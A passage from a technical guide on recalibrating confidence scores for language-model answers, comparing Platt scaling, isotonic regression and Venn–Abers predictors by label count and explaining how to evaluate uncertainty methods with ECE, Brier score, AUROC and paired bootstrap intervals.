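With 90 correct answers and 10 errors, the slope could easily come out one standard error too low or too high, at 0.63 or 1.37. Even if the overall level of the curve is right, a low-scoring answer that should get 0.67 would then get 0.76 with the lower slope or 0.57 with the higher one. A high-scoring answer that should get 0.976 would get 0.953 or 0.988, and the implied chance of error is almost four times as high at 0.953 as at 0.988.

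A flat map, which gives every answer the base rate, avoids this risk by ignoring the score. Whether that is wise depends on how informative the score is. With n labels, fitting one extra parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the average log loss on new answers. Ignoring a weak score adds about π(1 − π)d²/2, where π is the share of correct answers and d is the distance between the two mean scores in standard deviations. The two costs are equal when

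d² = 1/(nπ(1 − π)) = 1/N₊ + 1/N₋,

with N₊ correct and N₋ incorrect answers. The smaller count dominates this sum. The last column of the table converts the break-even d to an AUROC. With ten errors, a score with an AUROC below about 0.59 is better replaced by a constant, however many correct answers there are.

Clinical researchers also count events, meaning patients who have the outcome. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it before judging a model's calibration on new data, or, according to some guidance, 200 of each to draw a flexible calibration curve. If a model is 90% accurate, it takes about 1,000 labelled answers to get 100 wrong ones, and about 2,000 to get 200. These rules are for checking calibration, and a two-parameter map can be useful with fewer answers.

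### Where isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured how Platt scaling and isotonic regression improve with more labels. They recalibrated boosted decision trees on eight problems, repeatedly doubling the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, with ten trials per problem. Recalibration reduced the average squared error even with very small calibration sets. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 cases, which they attribute to isotonic regression being more flexible and so overfitting more easily. Platt scaling's softened labels also gave it some protection against overfitting.

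This experiment suited Platt scaling, because boosting had distorted the probabilities into an S shape on all eight problems. The figure of 2,000 is also an average over problems with very different base rates. One problem was to recognise the letter O, which made up 3% of the cases, so a calibration set of 32 held about one positive.

The scikit-learn guide, which gives the lower threshold of about 1,000 cases, cites *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, also by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005). That paper examines how much data the two maps need and covers a wider range of classifiers. The boosting study may help explain why this threshold is lower. In its comparison of ten learning methods using 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression already did slightly better than Platt scaling for six of them, including neural networks and naive Bayes. Niculescu-Mizil and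 Caruana suggest that a sigmoid was the wrong shape for those methods. Both thresholds refer to the total number of cases, regardless of whether 1,000 cases contain 500 errors or five.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the threshold depends on the shape. Suppose the raw scores are already calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the answers are correct. Any map fitted to a finite sample then makes them worse. Large-sample formulas give the average increase in the Brier score on new answers:

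- 0.32/n for Platt scaling on the log-odds;
- 0.34/n + 0.0009 for Platt scaling on the raw scores, where the constant is there because no curve in the family matches the identity map;
- 0.195/n^(2/3) for isotonic regression.

| Labels | Platt, log-odds | Platt, raw scores | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0044 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

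Isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling on raw scores at about 2,400 labels, but it never overtakes Platt scaling on log-odds, which has the right shape here. The constant of 0.0009 corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 in the probabilities. If the best Platt curve were typically off by 0.05, isotonic regression would overtake it before 500 labels, and if it were off by 0.10, before 100, so no single threshold can hold for every method.

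The table also shows that with 100 labels, even the best of the three maps typically moves an already calibrated probability by about 0.06. If the raw scores are off by less than that, recalibrating them will probably make them worse.

Aavola (2025), in *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, tested the methods with many more labels, 10,000 per run. This master's thesis from the University of Tartu used simulated data, so the true calibration maps were known. Aavola fitted each method to 100 fresh sets of labels for each of five maps, including one with plateaus near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Platt scaling and beta calibration gave stable results, but were consistently wrong wherever they could not fit the shape of the true map. Isotonic regression was closer on average, with an average error within about 0.03 at any score, though it varied slightly more in complex regions.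 With 10,000 labels, chance has so little effect that the comparison depends on how well each method can fit the map's shape, so these results don't show how the methods compare with a hundred labels.

Calibration error itself also takes many labels to estimate accurately. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024) derives an upper bound on the difference between the ECE measured on a finite dataset and the true calibration error. If accuracy changes smoothly with the score and the number of bins is chosen well, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labelled examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This rate holds with or without recalibration. Halving this bound takes eight times as many labels, whereas halving the error in the probabilities from a two-parameter curve of the right shape takes only four times as many.

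### One hundred labels per language model

*Pinocchio* offers recent evidence on language models. As their uncertainty method, Hayes and colleagues built a separate, smaller model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They fitted Platt and isotonic maps to its output in three settings, using about 100 labelled answers each time.

| Average or pooled ECE | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
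|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models absent from training | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| Three language models used in training | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Subject areas absent from training | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

In the first and third rows, both maps removed between 70% and 82% of the raw ECE, so a hundred labels are worth having when the raw scores are this bad. The study doesn't show which map is better. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE for all four models in the first row, averaged over 25 random splits, but Platt scaling had the lower ECE in the third.

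The tie in the second row is weak evidence, because each ECE comes from about 500 or 600 test answers in 15 bins. Even perfectly calibrated confidences would have an ECE of about 0.05 on a test set of that size if they were spread evenly. In the same row, isotonic regression also lowered the average AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866, as expected, because fitting it to 100 labels produces wide flat steps.

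A software default may explain Platt scaling's deficit in the first row. For its baseline methods, the study used scikit-learn's logistic regression with the default penalty on large coefficients. If Hayes and colleagues used the same setting for the 100-label fits, it would have flattened the Platt curves considerably. On calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty reduces the fitted slope from 5.2 to about 2.9 when there are 100 labels. A score of 0.95 then becomes 0.79 instead of 0.91, and ECE rises to about 0.08. That is enough to account for the deficit, but it makes Platt scaling's win in the third row harder to explain. The penalty matters much less with thousands of labels, because its weight stays fixed while the weight of the data grows.

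### A case where isotonic regression won with tens of labels

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, found that isotonic regression worked better than Platt scaling with only tens of labels. They wanted to measure how well image classifiers recognise rare categories, which make up at most 0.1% of the images, without labelling thousands of images. They estimated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's images that the classifier flags).

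Their procedure works in rounds. It fits a calibration map to the labels collected so far and uses the map to choose the most informative images to label next. The first batch has ten images, and each later one is twice as large. When they replaced isotonic regression with Platt scaling, the estimated F1 scores were less accurate. They point out that earlier comparisons had used fairly balanced categories and thousands of labels.

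The shortage of labels alone is a poor explanation, because having few labels normally favours the more restricted map. How Poms and colleagues collected the labels probably mattered more. They chose the images actively, which supplied the positives that a map needs. If 0.1% of images are positive, a random sample of 100 contains no positives about 90% of the time. When they used random samples instead, with fewer than 100 labels, neither map gave better F1 estimates than simple random sampling without a map.

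The isotonic map also benefited from being averaged, in the early rounds, with a second map, which was fitted to the classifier's own predictions instead of human labels and given less weight as labels came in. The distribution of scores may have favoured isotonic regression too. Scores for a rare category tend to cluster near zero, where a Platt curve on raw scores can fit badly, and when the misfit is large, isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling with very few labels. Finally, the comparison measured errors in F1, not in the probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence for using isotonic regression on 50 randomly chosen answers.

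Choosing which answers to label is useful more generally. Picking them by score doesn't bias the map, because the map describes accuracy at each score, and that doesn't depend on how many answers with that score are labelled. If a model is right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on its lowest-scoring fifth, 100 random answers will contain about 10 errors, while 100 from the lowest fifth will contain about 30. Some labels should still go to high-scoring answers, or the top of the map will be extrapolation. But picking answers by whether they are correct changes the base rate and shifts the whole map, just as undersampling does. A test set must also remain a random sample, or be weighted to resemble one.

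### Venn–Abers predictors

Venn–Abers predictors are a version of isotonic regression that shows how much the result depends on a single label. In the simplified form that Aavola describes, a new answer goes through two fits:

1. Add the new answer's score to the calibration set with the label "incorrect", run isotonic regression, and read off the fitted value p₀ at that score.
2. Replace the label with "correct", run it again, and read off p₁.

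The six-answer example had the scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 and the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. If a new answer with a score of 0.95 is given the label 0, it is pooled with the two correct answers just below it, so p₀ = 2/3. If it is given the label 1, it gets the highest value on the map, so p₁ = 1. Ordinary isotonic regression would give it a confidence of 1.

| Score of the new answer | p₀ | p₁ | Midpoint | p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) |
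|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The last two columns show two ways to turn the pair into one probability. Aavola uses the midpoint. The formula in the last column, from *Large-scale probabilistic predictors*, suits log loss and gives a value closer to 0.5 than the midpoint. Both give values strictly between 0 and 1, so they avoid the infinite log loss that ordinary isotonic regression risks.

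The method guarantees that one of the two probabilities, p₀ or p₁, is calibrated, provided that the calibration answers and the new one come from the same source in random order. The calibrated probability is the one fitted with the new answer's true label, which nobody knows in advance, so the guarantee is most useful when p₀ and p₁ are close together.

The gap between p₀ and p₁ measures the influence of one more label. It does not include the uncertainty left by all the other labels, so the pair is usually much too narrow to be a confidence interval for the true probability. Suppose the new answer falls in a block of 20 calibration answers, half of them correct, and stays in that block with either label. Then p₀ = 10/21 and p₁ = 11/21, a gap of 0.05. The standard error of a share estimated from those 20 answers is 0.11, so a 95% interval would be about nine times as wide.

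With large calibration sets, the midpoint is nearly the same as the ordinary isotonic value, so the extra work is mainly useful when labels are few. The simplified method needs two isotonic fits for each new answer, unless the software computes them in advance.

### When holding out labels makes a model worse

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers, using the two-class tasks in TabArena, a collection of tabular datasets. On average, log loss fell by 14.2% with Venn–Abers predictors, 13.7% with beta calibration and 9.8% with Platt scaling. It rose slightly with isotonic regression and markedly with the fifth method, Pearsonify. Isotonic regression still reduced the average Brier score by 3.7%, so a few outputs at or near 0 and 1 probably caused its poor log loss.

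These are averages, and each method often failed to improve log loss. Beta calibration improved it in 67% of cases, Venn–Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in just under 50%. Much of Platt scaling's average improvement must therefore come from large gains on badly calibrated classifiers. Beta calibration helped more often than Venn–Abers predictors, but they had fewer extreme deteriorations, which is a reason to prefer them when a bad result would do serious harm.

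Recalibration seldom helped three of the strongest classifiers: TabICL (a neural network pre-trained to learn from tables), CatBoost (which uses boosted trees) and the explainable boosting machine. One likely reason is that their probabilities were already good, so a fitted map mostly added noise. Another, which Manokhin and Grønhaug point out, is that they took the calibration set out of the training data, so each recalibrated classifier had learned from fewer examples than the uncalibrated one. Their comparison measures both effects together. They could have separated them by also testing an uncalibrated classifier trained on the smaller set.

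The benchmark therefore helps people who train classifiers decide whether to set aside some of their labels for recalibration. It is less relevant to someone who uses an existing language model and scores its answers by likelihood or agreement. Those scores are computed without labels, so using labels to fit a recalibration map doesn't leave fewer for the model. The trade-off does apply if the uncertainty method itself learns from labels, as *Pinocchio* does.

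Cross-fitting largely avoids this problem. scikit-learn offers two versions for classifiers, chosen with the "ensemble" setting. Both split the data into folds and, for each fold, train a copy of the classifier on the other folds, so every example gets a score from a copy that was not trained on it.

- With "ensemble" on, which is the default, each copy gets its own map, fitted only on the fold that copy did not see. The final probability is the average over all the recalibrated copies.
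- With it off, the software pools the scores from all the folds, fits a single map to them and applies it to a classifier trained on all the data.

The default can be a poor choice when labels are scarce. With 100 examples and five folds, each map is fitted to only 20 labels, which include about two errors at 90% accuracy. If the folds are random, there is a 43% chance that at least one contains no errors, which leaves its map with nothing to learn from. Stratified folds prevent this by spreading the errors evenly, but two errors are far too few to fit a slope. Averaging the five maps reduces some of the noise. Turning the setting off fits a single map using all ten errors, but assumes that the final classifier's scores behave like those of the copies.

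When the scores already exist, cross-fitting is simpler and can be used to test the map. With 100 labelled answers and five folds, each map is fitted on 80 answers and tested on the other 20, so all 100 contribute to the test result. The final map can then be fitted on all 100. The test slightly understates the final map's quality because the tested maps were fitted on fewer labels. Answers to the same question should stay in the same fold, or the test results will look too good.

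With only 100 labelled answers, a cross-fitted Brier score or log loss is more useful than ECE. At 90% accuracy and with ten equal-sized bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.08 from sampling noise.

### Labels from the wrong population

More labels don't help if they come from the wrong population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) split the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, into 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing, and trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease. Eniolade then applied the version of each classifier with the lowest ECE to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. For four of the five classifiers, that was the version with isotonic regression.

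| | Test patients, Vellore | Patients in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Share with kidney disease | 62.5% (whole dataset) | 23.7% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

An ECE of 0.76 is about as bad as it could be. If a classifier gave every Boston patient a probability of 1 of having kidney disease, its ECE would be 1 − 0.237 = 0.763. Four of the five classifiers came within 0.01 of that, so they must have given nearly every patient a probability close to 1.

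The calibration maps were only partly responsible for the poor results in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The classifiers could no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones, and no calibration map can fix that. The fifth classifier did just as badly without any recalibration. Still, the low ECEs in Vellore did not predict the failure in Boston.

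A few local labels would have fixed the calibration but not the ranking. Someone who had labels for 20 randomly chosen Boston patients could have given every patient the same probability, the share of those 20 who had the disease. That probability would typically be off by about 0.08, roughly a tenth of the classifiers' error, so it would mislead a doctor much less.

When only the base rate has changed, as after undersampling, and the scores still separate the classes as before, adding a constant to the log-odds is enough. For example, if the base rate falls from 62.5% to 23.7%, the constant is −1.68, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.43. This needs no new labels if the new base rate is known. Otherwise, one can keep the slope from the larger, older calibration set and fit only the intercept on the new labels, since a slope fitted on a handful of new errors would probably be worse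 than the old one.

The results for unfamiliar subject areas in *Pinocchio* are more encouraging. The raw probabilities were also badly off there, but recalibrating with about 100 labels from the new area removed most of the ECE. The method still ranked answers better than chance, so its scores contained information the recalibration map could use.

### Choosing a map by the number of labels

The first thing to check is whether the labelled examples resemble the questions the method will face. If they don't, collecting 20 or 100 that do helps more than any choice of map. The second is whether the raw scores need correcting, since a map fitted on few labels can easily make nearly calibrated scores worse. After these checks, the number of labels with the rarer outcome, usually errors, is a better guide to choosing a map than the total.

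| Labels with the rarer outcome | Total at 90% accuracy | Reasonable choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Under 100 | The base rate for every answer, or an older map with a new intercept | With ten errors, the standard error of a slope of 1 is already 0.37 |
| 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Platt scaling with softened labels and no penalty, on the log-odds if the scores are probabilities | The learning curves of Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana; the 100-label results in *Pinocchio* |
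| 100 to 200 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Beta calibration or Venn–Abers predictors | The average gains and success rates that Manokhin and Grønhaug report |
| More than 200 | Over 2,000 | Isotonic regression with smoothed ends, or Venn–Abers predictors | The same learning curves; Aavola's simulations with 10,000 labels |

The boundaries are rough, and the evidence for the third row is indirect because the benchmark averages over datasets of different sizes. If accuracy visibly jumps at some score, too sharply for a smooth curve to follow, isotonic regression is worth trying with well under 2,000 labels. Cross-fitted log loss can help decide between neighbouring rows, but if the difference in loss is small compared with its variation between folds, the map with fewer parameters is safer.

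## Comparing two uncertainty methods from start to finish

In this invented example, a model answered 1,000 test questions, 700 of them correctly. Two uncertainty methods scored those answers, and each did better than the other on two of four measures.

| | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| | 0.85 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 |
| | 0.75 | 200 | 55 | 0.275 |
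| Method B | 0.75 | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| | 0.65 | 400 | 250 | 0.625 |

### Working out the four measures

A is overconfident in all three groups, and its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.18. B is off by 0.025 in only one group, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01. Perfectly calibrated scores with B's two values would have an average ECE of about 0.016 on a test set of this size, so there is no sign that B is miscalibrated.

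AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 700 correct answers with each of the 300 incorrect ones, which gives 210,000 pairs. With A, the correct answer scores higher in 140,775 pairs and ties in 50,950. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 166,250/210,000, or 0.79. With B, the correct answer scores higher in 67,500 pairs and ties in 105,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.57.

The raw Brier score is 0.2115 for A and 0.2065 for B. An ideal recalibration map would replace each score with its group's accuracy and leave only the refinement loss, which is 0.153 for A and 0.206 for B.

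| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECE | 0.18 | 0.01 | B |
| Raw Brier score | 0.2115 | 0.2065 | B |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.57 | A |
| Brier score after ideal recalibration | 0.153 | 0.206 | A |

Ferrer and Ramos recommend making a proper score easier to interpret by dividing it by the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Here the constant forecast is 0.7 and its Brier score is 0.21. The ratio for A's raw probabilities is 1.01, so they are slightly worse than always forecasting 0.7. Recalibration lowers A's ratio to 0.73. B's ratio is 0.98 before and after recalibration, so B is well calibrated but gives the user almost no information beyond the base rate.

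### A decision at 0.8

The last column shows the total loss for someone who acts on an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. Each wrong answer they act on adds 4, and each right answer they discard adds 1. A threshold of 0.8 is the best one for this ratio of losses.

| | Answers acted on | Accuracy of those | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 800 | 81% | 675 |
| A, recalibrated | 500 | 90% | 450 |
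| B, raw or recalibrated | 0 | – | 700 |

The raw and recalibrated versions of A differ only in whether the 300 answers with a score of 0.85 are acted on or discarded. Acting on them costs 420, because 105 are wrong, while discarding them costs 195.

Raw A has a slightly lower loss than B at this threshold, although its raw Brier score is worse. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, and B would do better than raw A at a threshold of 0.7 with the losses adjusted to match. Someone who will always use the same threshold should therefore compare losses at that threshold.

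The user could get the same 500 answers without a map by raising the threshold on A's raw score to 0.9. With several groups of questions, the user would need a separate threshold for each group. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) gives an example with Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options. The test used 1,065 synthetic questions, grouped by question type and number of options. Accepting answers with a raw confidence of at least 0.9 covered 34.0% of the questions, and 16.0% of those answers were wrong. After recalibrating each group, the same threshold covered 29.0% of the questions, and 5.8% of those answers were wrong.

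They also chose thresholds to aim for an error rate of 10%:

| | Questions answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, raw confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, recalibrated confidence | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| One threshold per group, raw confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Laya was very overconfident on questions with more than ten options. To exclude these errors, a single threshold on the raw confidences had to be so high that it also excluded nearly everything else. Khan and Misri conclude that most of the gain came from treating the groups separately, which can be done with either a recalibration map or a set of thresholds, though both need labels.

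### The procedure on real data

1. Have both methods score the same answers.
2. Divide the labelled answers into a calibration set and a test set before computing any results, and keep answers to the same question together.
3. Choose a family of maps according to the number of errors in the calibration set, and fit one map per method on the same calibration answers.
4. Check the sign and size of each slope, and draw a reliability diagram for each method before and after recalibration.
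5. Compute AUROC, ECE and a proper score on the test set, for the raw and the recalibrated scores.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong when the method also helps to choose the answer. Ghinassi and colleagues used each method's own scores to break ties for the most common sampled answer. Ties occurred on 28.9% of the questions with Gemini and 14.2% with MiniCPM, so two methods could be scoring different answers to those questions. In a follow-up analysis, they avoided this by using the answer chosen by self-consistency for every method.

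The split in step 2 should match the intended use. When Khan and Misri fitted a temperature to each group and tested it on random folds, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they held out each of their seven question sets in turn, the average fell only to 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the sets. The held-out result is the better guide for someone who expects new kinds of questions.

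The invented example shows what to look for in step 4. If the calibration set has the same proportions as the test set, Platt scaling on the raw scores fits A almost perfectly, with a slope of about 16. Platt scaling on the log-odds would give the three groups 0.91, 0.59 and 0.34 instead of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.275. In the second reliability diagram, the middle point would lie above the diagonal and the lowest one below it. This misfit adds only about 0.002 to A's Brier score, but that could change which method scores better when the two are closer.

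An enormous slope usually means the fit has failed. For one of Khan and Misri's groups, a basic fitting routine produced slopes of up to 79,820. The average ECE after Platt scaling was 0.139 with this routine and 0.078 when they limited the size of each fitting step.

### Intervals for paired differences

A difference between two methods needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap can provide one for any of these measures. It draws many new datasets of the same size from the original with replacement, so some answers appear several times in a new dataset and others not at all. The spread of the results across these datasets shows how much they depend on which answers were in the sample.

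The bootstrap should resample answers and keep both methods' scores for each one, so that every replicate compares the methods on the same answers. In the invented example, B leads by 0.005 on the raw Brier score. If the two methods' scores are unrelated among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the standard error of this difference is about 0.0045. The 95% interval then runs from −0.004 to 0.014, so 1,000 answers aren't enough to establish that B is better on this measure. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 0.012. A's lead of 0.053 after recalibration is about eight times its paired standard error.

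For the same reason, overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equally good. On Gemini's answers, the intervals for pooled AUROC were 0.592 to 0.634 for Ghinassi and colleagues' combined embedding score and 0.576 to 0.618 for self-consistency. These overlap, but the paired difference was 0.016, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.025, which excludes zero.

Other recent studies use paired bootstraps. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) resamples questions within each dataset, keeping each question's predictions from before and after fine-tuning together. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses 2,000 paired bootstrap samples to test whether adjusting for the difference in accuracy between two language models changes which one is better calibrated. The order reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons, but only 122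 of the reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. A reversal in the point estimates alone is therefore weak evidence.

### Refitting the maps in the bootstrap

Resampling only the test answers gives intervals that are too narrow for recalibrated scores, because it treats the fitted maps as exact. Suppose the invented example has a calibration set of 200 answers, about 100 of which are in A's top group. If 90% of such answers are right, the observed share has a standard error of 0.030 in the calibration set and 0.013 among the 500 test answers. The gap between the map's probability and the observed accuracy depends on both shares, so its standard error is 0.033. A bootstrap of the test answers alone would reflect only the test set's 0.013.

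The decision at 0.8 can also change with the calibration set. B's top group would have about 120 of the 200 calibration answers. Its true accuracy is 75%, but there is a 12% chance that at least 80% of those 120 are right. The map would then assign the group a probability of at least 0.8, the user would act on 600 test answers at 75% accuracy, and the loss would rise from 700 to 850. Resampling the test answers would not reveal this risk, because B's two probabilities would be the same in every replicate.

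A bootstrap that includes the calibration set works as follows:

1. Draw a new calibration set with replacement from the original calibration questions.
2. Refit both methods' maps on it.
3. Draw a new test set with replacement from the original test questions, and apply the new maps.
4. Compute each measure for both methods and record the differences.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each difference.

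*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which is about language models that grade answers, resamples the calibration and test sets separately in this way 10,000 times. When a model has five runs per question, the paper averages those runs first, so that the question remains the unit of resampling.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how much refitting matters. They had a language model answer 300 questions by looking up articles in up to six steps. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. They compared these probabilities with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

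| ECE | Estimate | Interval without refitting | Interval with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, raw | 0.125 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.102 to 0.165 |
| Stated probability after isotonic regression | 0.028 | 0.018 to 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.133 |
| Step-number baseline (fitted) | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0.025 to 0.127 |

Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the two fitted scores and changed two conclusions about the raw stated probability. Without refitting, the baseline seemed to have a significantly lower ECE, but with refitting the interval for the difference included zero. The stated probability's advantage in AUROC changed from not significant to barely significant.

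The estimate of 0.028 is near the bottom of its interval, partly because resampling adds noise, which raises ECE. Each replicate also contains only about 63% of the distinct questions, so its maps are fitted to less data than the original maps were. Lin and colleagues say this may make the intervals slightly too wide. They used cross-fitting instead of a separate calibration set, and put all copies of a question in the same fold so that no map was tested on a question it had been fitted to.

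Refitting should matter less for the Brier score than for ECE. The Brier score is an average squared error, which is nearly flat around the best recalibration map, so small fitting errors hardly change it.

With many comparisons, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the baseline, and five of the 95% intervals excluded zero. Only two of the five differences remained significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. The small advantage in AUROC was not significant after the correction.

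Resampling only the test answers shows how precisely the test measured the performance of one fixed system. PyPI's *Toolkit for computing confidence intervals for system evaluation* distinguishes a system, whose parameters are all fixed, from a method, which someone still has to train. A company that has already fitted its map and will use exactly that map can use this narrower interval, but a reader who will fit a new map on other labels needs the wider one. For scores that come from a trained predictor, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest also retraining the predictor in each replicate to cover the variation between deployments.

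*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) strongly recommends confidence intervals over significance tests, because an interval shows the range of differences consistent with the data. This is particularly useful when a difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

### Three claims and their evidence

"Method A is better" can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different number.

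| Claim | Number that supports it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A orders answers better | Difference in AUROC between the raw scores | 0.79 against 0.57, so yes |
| A's scores can be used as they come | A's raw Brier score, compared with B's and the constant forecast's | 0.2115 against 0.2065 and 0.21, so no |
| A gives better probabilities once labels are available | Difference in Brier score after recalibration, on held-out answers | 0.153 against 0.206, so yes |

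Raw ECE helps explain the result for the second claim. Method A's raw scores do badly because they are overconfident, which a recalibration map can correct.

The third claim also depends on the number of labels. With only 50, replacing each score with its observed accuracy would add about 0.010 to A's Brier score and 0.008 to B's, so A's lead would shrink from 0.053 to 0.051. The same shrinkage could eliminate a lead of 0.002.

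The bootstrap resamples questions, not models, so we can't conclude from these numbers that A would also be better for another language model. Ye and colleagues tested for a consistent advantage across models with their score, which sums only the tokens that carry the meaning of a function call. Its average AUROC over eight models was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the sum over all tokens. But a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction, found no systematic advantage across the models.

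### Signs of a faulty comparison

Some faults are visible in the published numbers:

- ECE is exactly zero after isotonic regression or histogram binning. This usually means that the map was tested on its own fitting data. In Khan and Misri's study, cross-fitting raised the average ECE from zero to 0.108 for isotonic regression and 0.059 for histogram binning.
- The winner depends on the random split. In the same study, histogram binning beat Platt scaling by 0.059 to 0.078 on the first set of folds. Over ten sets of folds, Platt scaling averaged 0.046 and histogram binning 0.076.
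- The only evidence of significance comes from repeated splits of the same questions. Ghinassi and colleagues applied t-tests to 100 randomised runs, which show whether a result is stable across runs but not whether it would hold for new questions. They give bootstrap intervals over questions as well, and found that these reflected far more uncertainty than the variation between runs.
- AUROC changes after a single Platt map. The slope is probably negative, or the two AUROCs come from different answers.
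- The paper recalibrated only one of the methods, or rescaled the scores using the lowest and highest values in the test set.
- The evidence for a method is a low ECE after recalibration, without an AUROC or a proper score.

Pooled results can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Laya's pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average over its four groups was 0.143, because the largest group was underconfident and another was very overconfident. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated probability was too low by 0.17 at the first step and too high by 0.32 at the sixth. Isotonic regression on all the steps together reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028 but increased the overestimate at the sixth step to 0.41. Only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step, so they had little influence on the fit.

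### What to report

Lin and colleagues recommend reporting a calibration error, a proper score and a ranking measure together, because their three measures ranked the methods differently. Khan and Misri's checklist asks for both pooled and per-group ECE, computed with the same bins and given with bootstrap intervals. A reader also needs enough detail to check the comparison and repeat it:

- the number of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration and test sets, and how the researchers divided them;
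- the exact score, including its direction and what happens to missing values. Laya returns two numbers that could both pass for its confidence, and on the same questions their ECEs were 0.072 and 0.307;
- the family of maps, whether its input was the raw score or the log-odds, any limit on extreme scores or penalty on coefficients, and the fitted slopes;
- AUROC, ECE and a proper score before and after recalibration, with the rule for the bins and the Brier score of a constant forecast;
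- paired differences with intervals, what the bootstrap resampled and refitted, and how many comparisons the researchers made;
- results for each group of questions that differs clearly in difficulty;
- for any threshold of practical interest, the share of answers above it and their accuracy.

The base rate is worth reporting separately if it will differ in use. Ferrer and Ramos show how to recompute the Brier score and log loss for another base rate by reweighting the correct and incorrect answers. Readers can do this for their own case if a paper publishes its confidence scores and labels.
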